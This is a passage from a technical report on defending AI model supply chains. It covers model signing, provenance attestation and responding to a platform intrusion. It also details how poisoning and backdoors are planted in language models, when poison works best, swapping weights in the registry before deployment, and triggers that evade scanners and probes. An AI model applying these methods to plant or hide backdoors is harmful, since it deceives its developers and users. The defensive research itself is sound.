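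An attacker who can change the data order and read the training settings can also choose when to introduce the poison, which a web attacker cannot do. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, poison worked best when it was spread evenly through the data and was mostly ineffective when it all came at the beginning. Poison placed at the end worked if there was enough of it and the learning rate stayed constant, but not if the learning rate had fallen close to zero.

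Access to the developer's clean data may also help an attacker's backdoor survive fine-tuning. In an earlier version of their experiment, Zhan and colleagues allowed some overlap between the attacker's data and the developer's. The ordinary backdoor then survived fine-tuning at a rate of 40 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter model. In the stricter version, with no shared tasks, the rates were 20 and 8 per cent. The two versions also used different numbers of examples to plant the backdoor, so overlap may not explain the whole gap.

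An intruder who can replace weights can install a backdoor without getting any text into the training data, and can test it privately first. If the intruder swaps a base model, the backdoor still has to survive each team's fine-tuning. Swapping a finished model in the registry just before a team deploys it avoids this problem, because no later training can weaken the backdoor. Without later training, Zhan and colleagues' backdoor worked on all 100 test inputs.

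## Signed models and recorded lineage

If an intruder swaps a finished model in the registry, the file's digest changes. A digital signature exposes the change even if the intruder can rewrite the digests stored beside the model. The publisher computes the signature from the digest with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

A signature identifies who vouched for a file. If the fault came from a base model or a dataset, a team also needs a trustworthy record of what went into the model.

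### From a folder of files to a checked signature

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, published the OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that one signature covers all of a model's files, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer.

The signing tool first computes a digest for each file. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives two reasons for separate digests. A computer can process the files in parallel, and a user who needs only one of several formats can check those files alone. The tool can also split a very large file and compute a digest for each portion.

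The tool then writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its digest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes. It puts the list into a standard form so that the same files always produce the same manifest. It can also compute a single root digest for the whole list, which can be used to refer to the model in other documents.

Next, the publisher signs the manifest, using either a key it has held for years or a temporary one that exists for only a few minutes. Sigstore, a free signing service, supports temporary keys. The signer logs in through an identity provider, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties that identity to the key. The signing tool discards the key after use, so it can't be stolen later. The signature goes into a separate file and leaves the model unchanged.

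Sigstore also records each signature in a public log. The log combines its entries' digests in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one digest remains at the top. Changing an old entry would change the top digest, so anyone who had kept a copy of the earlier digest could detect the change. A company can watch the log for signatures in its name that it did not make. A signature made with an ordinary private key need not appear in any log, so the key's owner may never learn that it was misused.

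Before using the model, the recipient specifies whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that its tool checks both the claimed identity and the provider that confirmed it. Without this step, an intruder could pass the check by signing a malicious model under another name. The tool then verifies the signature on the manifest and recomputes the digests of the files on disk. The whole check fails if any digest differs from the one listed in the manifest.

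CoSAI recommends checking a model's signature just before the program loads the model into memory. In its attack on Vertex AI, Unit 42 swapped the model just after the upload, so a check during the upload would not have caught the swap.

Frequent checks take time. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that computing the digest of GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on a CPU. At the same speed, a file ten times as large would take over four minutes. Their software computes digests on the GPU instead and checks models up to 269 times faster. It can also store a digest for each layer, which lets an auditor confirm that fine-tuning changed only the intended layers.

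### An attestation for model F3

An OMS signature ties a model to a publisher but does not yet describe how the publisher made it. Maruseac and colleagues planned to add fields for training data and hardware. A provenance attestation provides the missing description in a signed statement of how, where and from what an artifact was made.

The formats come from ordinary software. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines an outer statement that contains the names and digests of the files it covers, the type of claim and the claim itself. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines the contents of one type of claim, which describes how a builder produced the files. The builder is the system that runs the job and writes the record. On a training platform, the builder would usually be the orchestrator or a service attached to it.

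On the example platform, the attestation for F3, which a team fine-tuned from base model B1, might contain these entries. The values are invented, and the digests are shortened.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | F3 weights, digest 91c4…; F3 configuration, digest 0be7… |
| Process | Supervised fine-tuning, 3,000 steps, learning rate 0.00001 |
| Input model | B1, digest 3fa0… |
| Input data | Customer-service examples, version 12, digest b72e… |
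| Code version | Commit 5d19… of the training repository |
| Container image | Digest e860… |
| Builder | The platform's fine-tuning service, worker 14 |
| Signer | The platform's attestation service |

A release service can check these entries automatically. It might accept F3 only if B1's digest is on the approved list, a second engineer has reviewed the code version, and the company's own service built the model. With in-toto, the platform's owner can also specify the order of the steps and who must carry out each one, so a model that hasn't been tested fails the check.

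SLSA's first level requires a record of how an artifact was built, the second requires a hosted build service to sign that record, and the third requires the service to keep the signing key out of reach of the job. The third requirement matters on a shared platform because a training job runs a tenant's own code. If that code could use the key, a malicious job could sign a false record that hides what it did.

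The attestation can contain only information the builder collects. At ByteDance, according to Tian's former colleagues, somebody had edited the copy of PyTorch installed on a machine. If the builder had recorded only the PyTorch version number, the entry would have looked normal and not revealed the edit. To capture the change, the builder would have had to record digests of the library files the job loaded.

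### Joining the records

Attestations are linked in a lineage graph, which has an arrow from job *i* to job *j* whenever an output of *i* has the same digest as an input of *j*. For example, F3's attestation lists 3fa0… as an input, and B1's attestation lists the same digest as its output and corpus C among its inputs. Together, the two attestations show the path from C through B1 to F3.

A merged model lists two or more input models. The graph can also include workers, so a search for "worker 14" would return every model that worker had produced.

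If a team converts B1 to another format without an attestation and fine-tunes the converted file, the missing record breaks the path, because the new model's input digest matches nothing on record. Public collections have many such gaps. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6 per cent of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face named a base model and only 7.1 per cent named a training dataset. Some of the models that named no base were trained from scratch, so the share missing this information is smaller than 70.4 per cent. A name in a model's description is also weaker evidence than a digest, because anyone can type it and the files it refers to can change.

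When no record exists, investigators may be able to infer a model's ancestry from the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes methods for testing whether one model is a fine-tuned or distilled version of another. Developers can also put identifying patterns into a model's weights or behaviour, but making these patterns survive later modification is an unsolved problem.

A bill of materials is an inventory of what a product contains. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began with software libraries and now cover AI. SPDX can record a model's settings and link the model to the datasets used to train and test it. CycloneDX can list a model's ancestors and include a model card, which describes the model's purpose, data and test results. In practice, an inventory may list only software. NVIDIA ships one with each of its packaged model services, called NIMs, that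 lists the libraries inside. It would help a team find a malicious copy of LiteLLM, but not a poisoned dataset.

Many teams already keep a detailed history in an experiment tracker such as MLflow or Weights & Biases, which logs each run's settings, code version, results and output files. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) object in *Atlas* that these tools typically store this information without authentication. An intruder who can write to the tracker may be able to change the history. Exporting each finished run to a signed attestation would preserve the detail and make later changes detectable.

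### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has gone furthest among the large publishers. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Another NVIDIA document describes covering all models as an eventual goal, which is consistent with the first statement if the goal includes other publishers' models. HiddenLayer, which helped write the standard, says that Google's Kaggle is also adopting it.

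CoSAI describes three stages of maturity. An organisation first signs individual models, then links each model's signature to the signatures of its inputs, and finally records training in enough detail for automatic rules to accept or reject a model. NVIDIA's signing is mostly at the first stage.

None of these announcements gives the number of users who check signatures. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, a NIM automatically compares its downloaded files with their expected checksums, but users must verify the signature separately, with another tool. Many probably skip this step and rely on the checksum, which an intruder might be able to replace along with the file.

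NVIDIA's instructions have a similar weakness, because they tell users to download the company's public certificate from NGC, the same service that supplies the models. An intruder who controlled the service could send a false certificate with a malicious model. A user who had saved the real certificate earlier, or obtained it elsewhere, would notice that the two certificates differed.

CoSAI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a compromised distributor altering a model, but this is true only for users who check the signature against an identity they learned independently. After the Hugging Face intrusion, such users could have checked for themselves whether signed models had been altered. The company did not say how it had determined that the public models were untouched.

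### What law and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pretrained components. The Act does not require anyone to sign a model, but once these rules apply, providers will have to document where their data came from and which pretrained systems they used. The systems will also have to log events while they operate.

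Since August 2025 the Act has also required providers of general-purpose models to document their training data for the authorities and publish a summary of it. Providers of the most capable models must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. A company can meet the documentation duties with a written report, which an intruder could alter as easily as any other file. Signed attestations would be stronger evidence, but they are voluntary.

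A second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, is more specific about inventories. It will require manufacturers of products with digital elements to draw up a software bill of materials, which must cover at least the top-level dependencies but is not a record of training data.

The closest official advice is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published in May 2025. It recommends digests to detect changes to stored data, digital signatures on approved revisions, and a signed, append-only record of provenance. The advice is voluntary and covers data more than finished models.

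Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* still recommends that AI teams borrow SLSA. In early 2025, Spoczynski and colleagues saw only early use of it for fine-tuning.

### When the signature is valid and the model is not

A compromised builder can produce a malicious model with a valid signature. This happened with software in LiteLLM's October compromise, when the project's own pipeline signed the malicious release. In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, the attackers inserted their code during the build, and the company's normal process then signed it. Better protection of the signing key would not have stopped them, although CoSAI cites the attack as an example of a leaked key.

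NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so if an intruder altered the weights between training and signing, the signature would cover the altered version. CoSAI therefore advises signing once as soon as training ends and again at publication. Comparing the two sets of digests would then show whether the files had changed in between.

Anyone who steals a long-lived key can sign whatever they like until its owner cancels it. Temporary keys reduce this risk, but a thief with the signer's login can still request a new one. The public log would show the false signature, but someone would have to be watching the log to notice it. The owner may also struggle to tell good signatures from bad ones made with the same identity, and may have to withdraw both.

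Lineage records can be accurate even when the training data is poisoned. Suppose an intruder alters corpus C to plant a backdoor before the platform trains B1. The builder correctly records the digests of the altered corpus and the resulting model, and F3's record is also correct. Every check passes, but F3 may still have inherited the backdoor. The attestations become useful once somebody discovers the change to C, because they identify the models that used that version.

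A faulty model's signature remains valid after a team replaces the model, so an intruder can put the old files back. To prevent this, the registry has to specify which version is current or reject signatures older than a set date. Infosecurity Magazine includes a recent timestamp among the conditions for approving a model.

### Prompts and configuration files

Many publishers sign only the weights or the container. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* tested what an attacker could do by changing the wrapper and configuration files around an untouched model. In its main tests on five models, the altered output appeared in 91 to 100 per cent of cases with no defence, and in 75 to 82 per cent when the signature covered other files but not the wrapper and configuration files.

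That fall should not count as protection, because a signature that does not cover the altered files has no obvious way to block them. The paper attributes results below 100 per cent to how tasks displayed, read or filtered the output. The added text was a harmless banner, chosen for ethical reasons, so the experiment shows control of the output but not how much damage an attacker could cause.

Signing the complete bundle and checking it when the model runs blocks the attack, as the paper acknowledges. OMS can already cover every file in a folder. This is difficult in practice because an application team may edit its prompts every day while the weights stay the same for months. Two signatures would solve this, one from the model's publisher for the weights and another from the application team for its own files.

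The paper also proposes a small program that compares the wrapper's digest with an approved value before each use and falls back to a neutral version if they differ. The program adds less than 0.5 per cent to response time. It logs the wrapper's digest with every answer, so an investigator can tell which answers passed through an altered file. It accepts a wrapper that was already malicious when it was approved.

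### Keys and logs outside the platform

A platform's owner can make false signatures harder to produce by keeping the signing key off the platform. *model-signing 1.1.1*, the package that implements OMS, supports hardware devices that sign with a key without revealing it. An intruder cannot copy the key from such a device, but one who controls the connected builder can still use the device to sign.

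A separate signing service should therefore verify each request before signing. It can compare the job's attestation with the orchestrator's own schedule, check that the inputs were approved, and wait for a person outside the training team to confirm the release. The service needs its own administrators and cloud account. At Hugging Face, the agents became administrators of two clusters within a second, and they would also have compromised a signing service running on either one.

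The log needs the same separation. Public Sigstore provides this for free, but anyone can read its entries, which could reveal when a company finishes a private model. Maruseac and colleagues list private Sigstore servers as an alternative. A company that runs its own server can send the log's top digest to an outside organisation every day. If an intruder then rewrote the log, it would no longer match the digest held outside.

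Signing models and recording their lineage takes few resources compared with training, but it slows releases. These measures fail if the signing service accepts a false report from a compromised worker.

### Rebuilding the model independently

The most direct way to check a builder's output for tampering is to repeat the work elsewhere and compare digests. This can work on a large scale for ordinary software. In continuous tests, more than 96 per cent of the packages in a recent version of Debian, a Linux system, come out identical when built twice under deliberately different conditions.

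Model compression should be a good candidate for checking by repetition, since it takes far less computing than training. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most downloaded repositories of compressed models in GGUF format. Two contained no usable model file, and none of the other 198 recorded enough about its build environment for an outsider to repeat the compression from the record alone. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of them, but the format has no field for the compiler, processor or arithmetic settings.

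Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight compressed files from four of the repositories. The published descriptions were not enough to reproduce any file in the most common format. They had to supply two missing details: whether the compiler combined multiplication and addition into a single rounded step and, for some models, how precisely the publisher had stored each part of the weights. With these details, seven of the eight files matched exactly on the type of processor most servers use, and five matched on ARM processors. The method failed for an older version of the compression software, whose output also depended on which processor instructions the build used.

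One compiler setting made the results agree on every platform tested. It worsened the model's perplexity by only 0.06 per cent but is not the software's default.

Exact agreement matters because a checker who tolerates small differences can also miss small changes made by an attacker. In one calibration, an attacker who spread changes evenly could alter up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights without exceeding the differences between honest builds. The statistical test also failed to detect a targeted change to the part of the model that represents words.

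A checker could save time by rebuilding only randomly chosen blocks. If an intruder altered a share *p* of the blocks, the chance of missing all of them in *k* checks is about *(1 − p)^k*. With 1 per cent of the blocks altered, 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Spot checks are a poor defence against a small, precise edit, because if the intruder altered only one block in a million, the same chance of finding it would take about three million checks.

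Rebuilding a compressed model from its original weights detects dishonest compression, but not malicious original weights. In the attack by Egashira and colleagues, harmful behaviour appears only after the weights are compressed. An honest rebuild would produce the same malicious file, so the digests would match.

Repeating an entire training run takes much more work, and has so far produced exact matches only for small models. A team can realistically repeat a complete fine-tuning job for an important application and short, randomly chosen stretches of a large run.

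### Atlas and attested hardware

If repeating a job costs too much, the machine can provide evidence of what it ran. Some processors can create a trusted execution environment, a protected area of memory that even the machine's administrator should be unable to read or change. The processor computes digests of the software loaded there and signs them with a key built on secrets in the chip, producing a report called a hardware attestation.

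Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, all at Intel Labs, built Atlas around this feature. Before a job starts, Atlas checks the digest and history of each input. The job then runs in the protected environment while a helper program records changes to the data, settings and weights. When the job ends, Atlas signs a record of the software, inputs and outputs with a key generated in that environment.

Each new record includes the digest of the attestation for every input. The record for F3 would therefore contain digests of both B1 and B1's record. An intruder who rewrote B1's history would break the link to F3 and to every other model made from B1. Atlas stores the records in a log that accepts additions but exposes deletions and changes.

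For a later user, Atlas first confirms that the expected parties signed the record and that the files match it. It then compares the reported software with the software that should have run, and finally follows the chain back as far as the user's rules require.

Spoczynski and colleagues connected their prototype to Kubeflow and used it to fine-tune the 2018 language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8 per cent longer in all their tests. Storing the results of earlier checks and running other checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half. They also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning Llama 2 in protected environments added less than 10 per cent overhead.

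An 8 per cent overhead would extend Olmo 3's base run by nearly four days, but the figure may not apply to a run that large because it comes from preliminary tests on small fine-tuning jobs. A large run also needs support for distributed training, which Spoczynski and colleagues list as future work, and GPU attestation, which they acknowledge was still difficult to integrate.

Atlas also assumes that the hardware has no known flaws, and it excludes physical attacks. In October 2025, eight months after Atlas was proposed, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described such an attack in *TEE.fail*. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and recovered the secret keys that Intel and AMD machines use to sign attestations. An attacker with these keys can make an ordinary machine look like a protected one.

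The attack requires physical access to a server, so it would not have helped the intruders at Hugging Face or on the Ray clusters, who worked remotely. It matters more to customers who use attestation because they do not trust the data centre's staff. An attacker could also use a key taken from one machine to produce false reports elsewhere, so a verifier should accept only machines on a list it maintains.

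Hardware attestation protects a training job from outside interference, such as by another tenant or a malicious administrator of the host. Even if the hardware were flawless, it would not prevent abuse of the builder's own instructions. An engineer who submits a poisoned dataset to an approved training program receives a true attestation that the program ran on that dataset.

### Proofs of training data

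Researchers have also looked for ways to test a claim about training data without trusting the machine that ran the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method in which the developer gives a verifier the data, its order, the code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier repeats selected stretches of the training. Because models predict recent training examples better than older ones, the verifier also checks whether each checkpoint predicts the data from the stretch just before it unusually well.

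Repeating a few stretches of a training run gives good evidence that the declared data was used, but weaker evidence that no other data was. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, and a verifier could easily miss undeclared documents in the stretches they didn't repeat.

Under an older method, proof of learning, the developer supplies training checkpoints that a verifier can partly reproduce. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang et al., 2023) showed that a dishonest developer could forge these checkpoints with less computation than training requires. Forgery is hard to rule out partly because the verifier has to tolerate small differences between honest runs.

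Cryptography can close that gap, but only with a great deal of computation. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing the data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports that proving a single training step on 16 images took about 15 minutes for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, a fine-tuning run of 3,000 steps would take about a month to prove, and current language models are hundreds or thousands of times larger than that image model.

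The proof commits the developer to a particular dataset, and a verifier can check the proof in a fraction of a second. The proof would still be valid if an intruder had already poisoned that dataset.

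## Finding and clearing contaminated models after an intrusion

A complete, signed training record can still describe a poisoned dataset. After an intrusion, the operator therefore has to work out which models the intruder could have affected, keep the dangerous ones out of use and decide how to replace them.

Suppose an intruder could write to the example platform from day 10 to day 14. Its models finished training on these days:

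| Models | Made from | Finished | Applications using them directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Corpus C | Day 2 | 0 |
| F1, F2 | B1 | Day 6 | 4 |
| B2 | Corpus C | Day 12 | 0 |
| F3, F4 | B1 | Day 13 | 4 |
| F5, F6 | B2 | Day 20 | 4 |

### Four, eight or twelve suspect applications

The quickest search lists every model that finished training while the intruder had access. It returns B2, F3 and F4. No application uses B2 directly, so the operator would flag only the four applications built on F3 and F4.

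This search misses F5 and F6. Both jobs may have used their own clean data and started after the intruder left, but they began with B2's weights, which the intruder could have altered. Following the lineage records from B2 adds F5, F6 and their four applications, bringing the total to eight.

The search should also cover each job's whole running time. A search by finishing date would miss a job that ran from day 12 to day 16, even though that job would have read files during the intrusion.

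The remaining four applications use F1 and F2. The intruder arrived too late to interfere with their training but may have replaced the finished files in the registry. Digests recorded on day 6 would expose a replacement if the operator stored them where the intruder could not change them. If the intruder could write to the registry and no such digests exist, all twelve applications are suspect.

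Old copies can sometimes make up for missing digests. If one application downloaded F1 on day 7 and kept the file on its own server, the operator can compare that copy with the one in the registry. An application that fetches its model at every restart has no old copy to compare, and it may be running a replaced file even though nobody has released a new version since day 6.

A suspect application may be clean. If the logs show that the intruder's credentials allowed writing only to F3's folder, the list of suspect applications shrinks to the two built on F3. That conclusion depends on the logs being accurate, and an intruder with administrator rights may have been able to edit them.

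### If the intruder arrived earlier or later

The intruder arrived no later than the date of the first suspicious log entry. The intrusion may have begun earlier, because systems delete old logs and intruders remove traces. The next table shows how the count changes, assuming that outside digests have ruled out replaced files.

| First day of access | Applications found by finishing date | Applications found by lineage | Base models in doubt |
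|---|---|---|---|
| Day 13 | 4 | 4 | None |
| Day 10 | 4 | 8 | B2 |
| Day 5 | 8 | 12 | B2 |
| Day 1 | 8 | 12 | B1 and B2 |

If the intruder arrived on day 5 but the operator assumes day 10, four suspect applications stay in service. Moving the date from day 5 to day 1 adds no applications, but it makes B1 suspect, so the teams have no trusted base from which to rebuild F1 to F4.

An operator can also choose too early a date. If the intruder really arrived on day 13, assuming day 10 means withdrawing four healthy applications and retraining B2 unnecessarily. That wastes money but does not leave a backdoor in use. The safer starting date is therefore the last day on which independent evidence, such as a comparison with outside digests, showed that the platform was clean. The operator can choose a later date if findings from the investigation justify it.

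The end date should be set with the same care. If a stolen key still worked on day 18, the intruder could have interfered with F5 and F6 directly, even if the operator had removed every malicious program on day 14.

### The order of the response

The operator should first freeze promotion, so that no new model enters the registry or goes into service. A freeze on day 14 would have kept F5 and F6 from reaching their four applications. The freeze has to include scheduled retraining, merging and compression, which can spread a contaminated model without anyone deciding to release it. Existing applications can keep running in the meantime, so a freeze causes little disruption.

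The operator should next preserve evidence, because restarting a worker erases its memory and deleting a suspect model destroys the file that a scanner would examine. It should copy the suspect weights, checkpoints, datasets, container images, worker disks and logs to storage that cannot be accessed with any credential on the platform. It should also copy applications' stored requests, since some may contain the trigger.

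Operators should take dangerous applications offline without waiting for the copying to finish, because taking an application offline leaves its weights intact. Suppose F3 runs an agent that can change production code, F4 drafts letters, and F5 sorts customer reviews. The agent should stop at once or lose its permissions. The letter-writing application can continue if a person approves each letter, and the review sorter if somebody checks samples of its work. The number of users is a poor guide to urgency, because an internal tool with ten users and access to payments can do more harm than a popular summariser.

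Restoring comes last, after the operator has replaced the credentials and rebuilt the machines, as Hugging Face began to do within days of its intrusion. Otherwise, an intruder who still has a working key could alter the restored models too. In the example, the last trusted point is the end of day 9, so the operator would restore corpus C, the training code, the container images and B2's latest checkpoint as they stood then, along with the original files of B1, F1 and F2. A backup made on day 11 might contain the intruder's changes.

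### Scanning the suspect models

Testing the weights might reduce the number of suspect models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, report how often Microsoft's scanner fails. The scanner looks for triggers among the fragments of training data that a model has memorised. It collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings and keeps the ten recurring strings that look most like triggers. It then puts each string in front of 24 simple questions. If one string makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor.

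The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence. In the other five, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or ranked below tenth. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5 per cent of the time.

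These figures help to interpret a clean scan. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that F3 has a fixed-sentence backdoor. The scanner misses about 12 per cent of these backdoors, so after a clean scan the chance falls to 0.5 × 0.12 ÷ (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5), or about 11 per cent. That may be low enough for an application that sorts reviews but not for an agent that can change production code.

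Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested two rival scanners on the fixed-sentence backdoors. BAIT tries to reconstruct the response the attacker wanted. ICLScan places a dummy backdoor in the prompt, on the theory that a poisoned model will adopt it more readily than a clean one.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
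| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The scanner's developers ran this comparison on models they had poisoned themselves, which may favour their tool. BAIT's rates also fit groups of 7 and 13 models better than 6 and 12, so the groups may not have been exactly the same. ICLScan did worse even though the testers gave it the attacker's exact sentence, which a real investigator would rarely know.

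*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes another scanner that raised false alarms. In a first trial on three backdoored and five clean models, it marked clean models as suspicious because it found anomalies in them, even though it found no harmful action. An operator who withdrew every suspicious model would therefore withdraw clean ones too.

### Triggers that scanners miss

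Microsoft's scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic idea on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment used a single sampling setting, so it tests the idea more than the full scanner, but it suggests that a model may not repeat a trigger that consists of a topic and a tone.

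Qin, Hua and colleagues made the investigator's task easier by assuming that the harmful action was already known. They looked only for the circumstances that triggered it, such as a particular year. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, and in the smallest Gemma model a single token worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can produce the harmful response. A scanner can therefore detect a backdoor without finding the exact trigger, but a filter that blocks only the exact trigger will not protect an application. An attacker could make scanning harder by training the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

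A detector that works on one kind of model does not reliably work on another. The US TrojAI programme tested detectors from three of its image-classification competitions on each other's models, and several that had done well in their own competition did poorly elsewhere. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, looking for statistical oddities in the weights is fast but much less effective on large models. Searching for the trigger takes more computing but was arguably the most successful approach.

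The programme also found "natural Trojans", weaknesses that a model develops by learning a false shortcut from ordinary data, such as connecting cows with grass. A positive scan therefore does not prove that the intruder planted anything. To check, the operator can run the same scan on a version of the model from before day 10. If the older version has the same weakness, the intruder probably did not cause it.

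A clean scan of a base model does not clear the models made from it either. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning itself is the trigger. B2 might pass every test while F5 and F6 misbehave, so the operator has to scan all three.

Monitoring can catch some backdoors that a scan missed. One method uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity as it answers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, on deliberately backdoored models, probes had a more than 99 per cent chance of scoring a random harmful case above a random normal one. This figure is not the share of attacks a probe would block. The developers did not need to know the trigger to build the probes, but a probe can detect the backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. Probes are therefore more useful for monitoring a running application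 than for clearing a model beforehand, and they may fail if the attacker trained the backdoor to evade them.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners cannot detect every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two results about classifiers, each under its own assumptions.

In one construction, the attacker adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the input, and a valid signature changes the classifier's answer. If nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key, a tester who can only send inputs has no practical way to find an input on which the altered and original models differ. The method works with any classifier, but someone who can inspect the weights might notice the added check.

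In the other construction, mentioned earlier, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the data. The proof covers only two simple kinds of classifier, one built on random Fourier features (a fixed random transformation of the input) and the other a neural network with a single hidden layer. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems can't be solved efficiently. These problems concern lattices for the first classifier and a hidden group of connected points in a random graph for the second.

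If those assumptions hold, then no efficient test can catch every backdoor in every classifier. Most backdoors may still be detectable, since an attacker has to use a special construction to get this protection. An intruder cannot use this method if a trusted service outside the job supplies the random numbers and the operator can verify that the job used them.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result for defenders when attackers work only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model must learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender who has as many correctly labelled examples can learn the rule with the same training procedure, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the attacker's model.

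Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers. In the easy version, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models applied the rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction reached 85 to 93 per cent. In the hard version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and neither the models nor the reconstruction did better than guessing.

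The defender needs examples of the trigger, which is another reason to preserve an application's requests. Kaneko also tried generating examples with an existing trigger-search method. This worked well for triggers that required one or two strings, but when a trigger required ten at once, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The result doesn't cover an intruder who edits weights or controls the random numbers, as someone with write access to a training platform might.

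### Tracing bad behaviour to training data

If an investigator has an example of the harmful behaviour, influence functions may help to find the records that caused it. They estimate how the model would change if one training record were missing, without actually retraining it:

*change in L(x) ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)*

*x* is the harmful answer, *z* is the training record and *n* is the number of records. *L* is the loss, which is low when the model assigns an answer a high probability, and ∇*L* is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest. *H* measures how sharply the average training loss over all *n* records curves around the finished model. A large positive result means that the model would be less likely to give the harmful answer without *z*, so *z* should be examined more closely.

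For a model with 7 billion weights, *H* would have about 49 billion billion entries, so investigators have to approximate it. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to find poisoned records and then remove their effect. It tested the method on image models, including against an attack that leaves every label correct. Its success on image models does not show that the method works on a large language model.

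Poison is also harder to find when it is spread over many records. If 250 documents are used to train the same backdoor into a model, as in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, so each would get a low score even though together they cause the behaviour.

The operator can use the dates of the intrusion to narrow the search considerably. If the data store keeps old versions, the operator can compare the day 9 version of corpus C with the day 14 version. The differences will include every record the intruder altered, so the operator needs influence scores only if there are too many legitimate changes to inspect.

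Microsoft's scanner may also help find poisoned records, because the strings it extracts from a model may come from them. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored Phi-4-mini models with the data used to plant the backdoor. The training examples that most often had close matches among the outputs all contained the trigger. An operator could search the training corpus for the extracted strings, although a model may not reproduce every poisoned record.

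### Rolling back, retraining or removing the backdoor

Olmo 3's base run gives a rough idea of what retraining costs. At $2 per GPU-hour, 47 days on 1,024 GPUs comes to about $2.3 million. Suppose B2 costs the same. If the operator has a trusted checkpoint from the end of day 9, it has to repeat only the last three days of training, for about $150,000. These sums cover only computing, not staff, testing or the cost of unavailable applications.

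| Remedy | What it needs | How well it removes the backdoor | Cost for B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an older finished model | A copy from before the intrusion | Completely, if the start date is right | Almost no computing, but users lose later improvements |
| Resume from a checkpoint | A checkpoint, data and code from before the intrusion | Completely, if the start date is right | About 3 days and $150,000 |
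| Retrain from the beginning | Clean data and code | Completely, if no poison remains in the data | About 47 days and $2.3 million |
| Remove the backdoor from the weights | The suspect model and usually some clean data | Uncertain | Usually far less than retraining, plus extensive testing |

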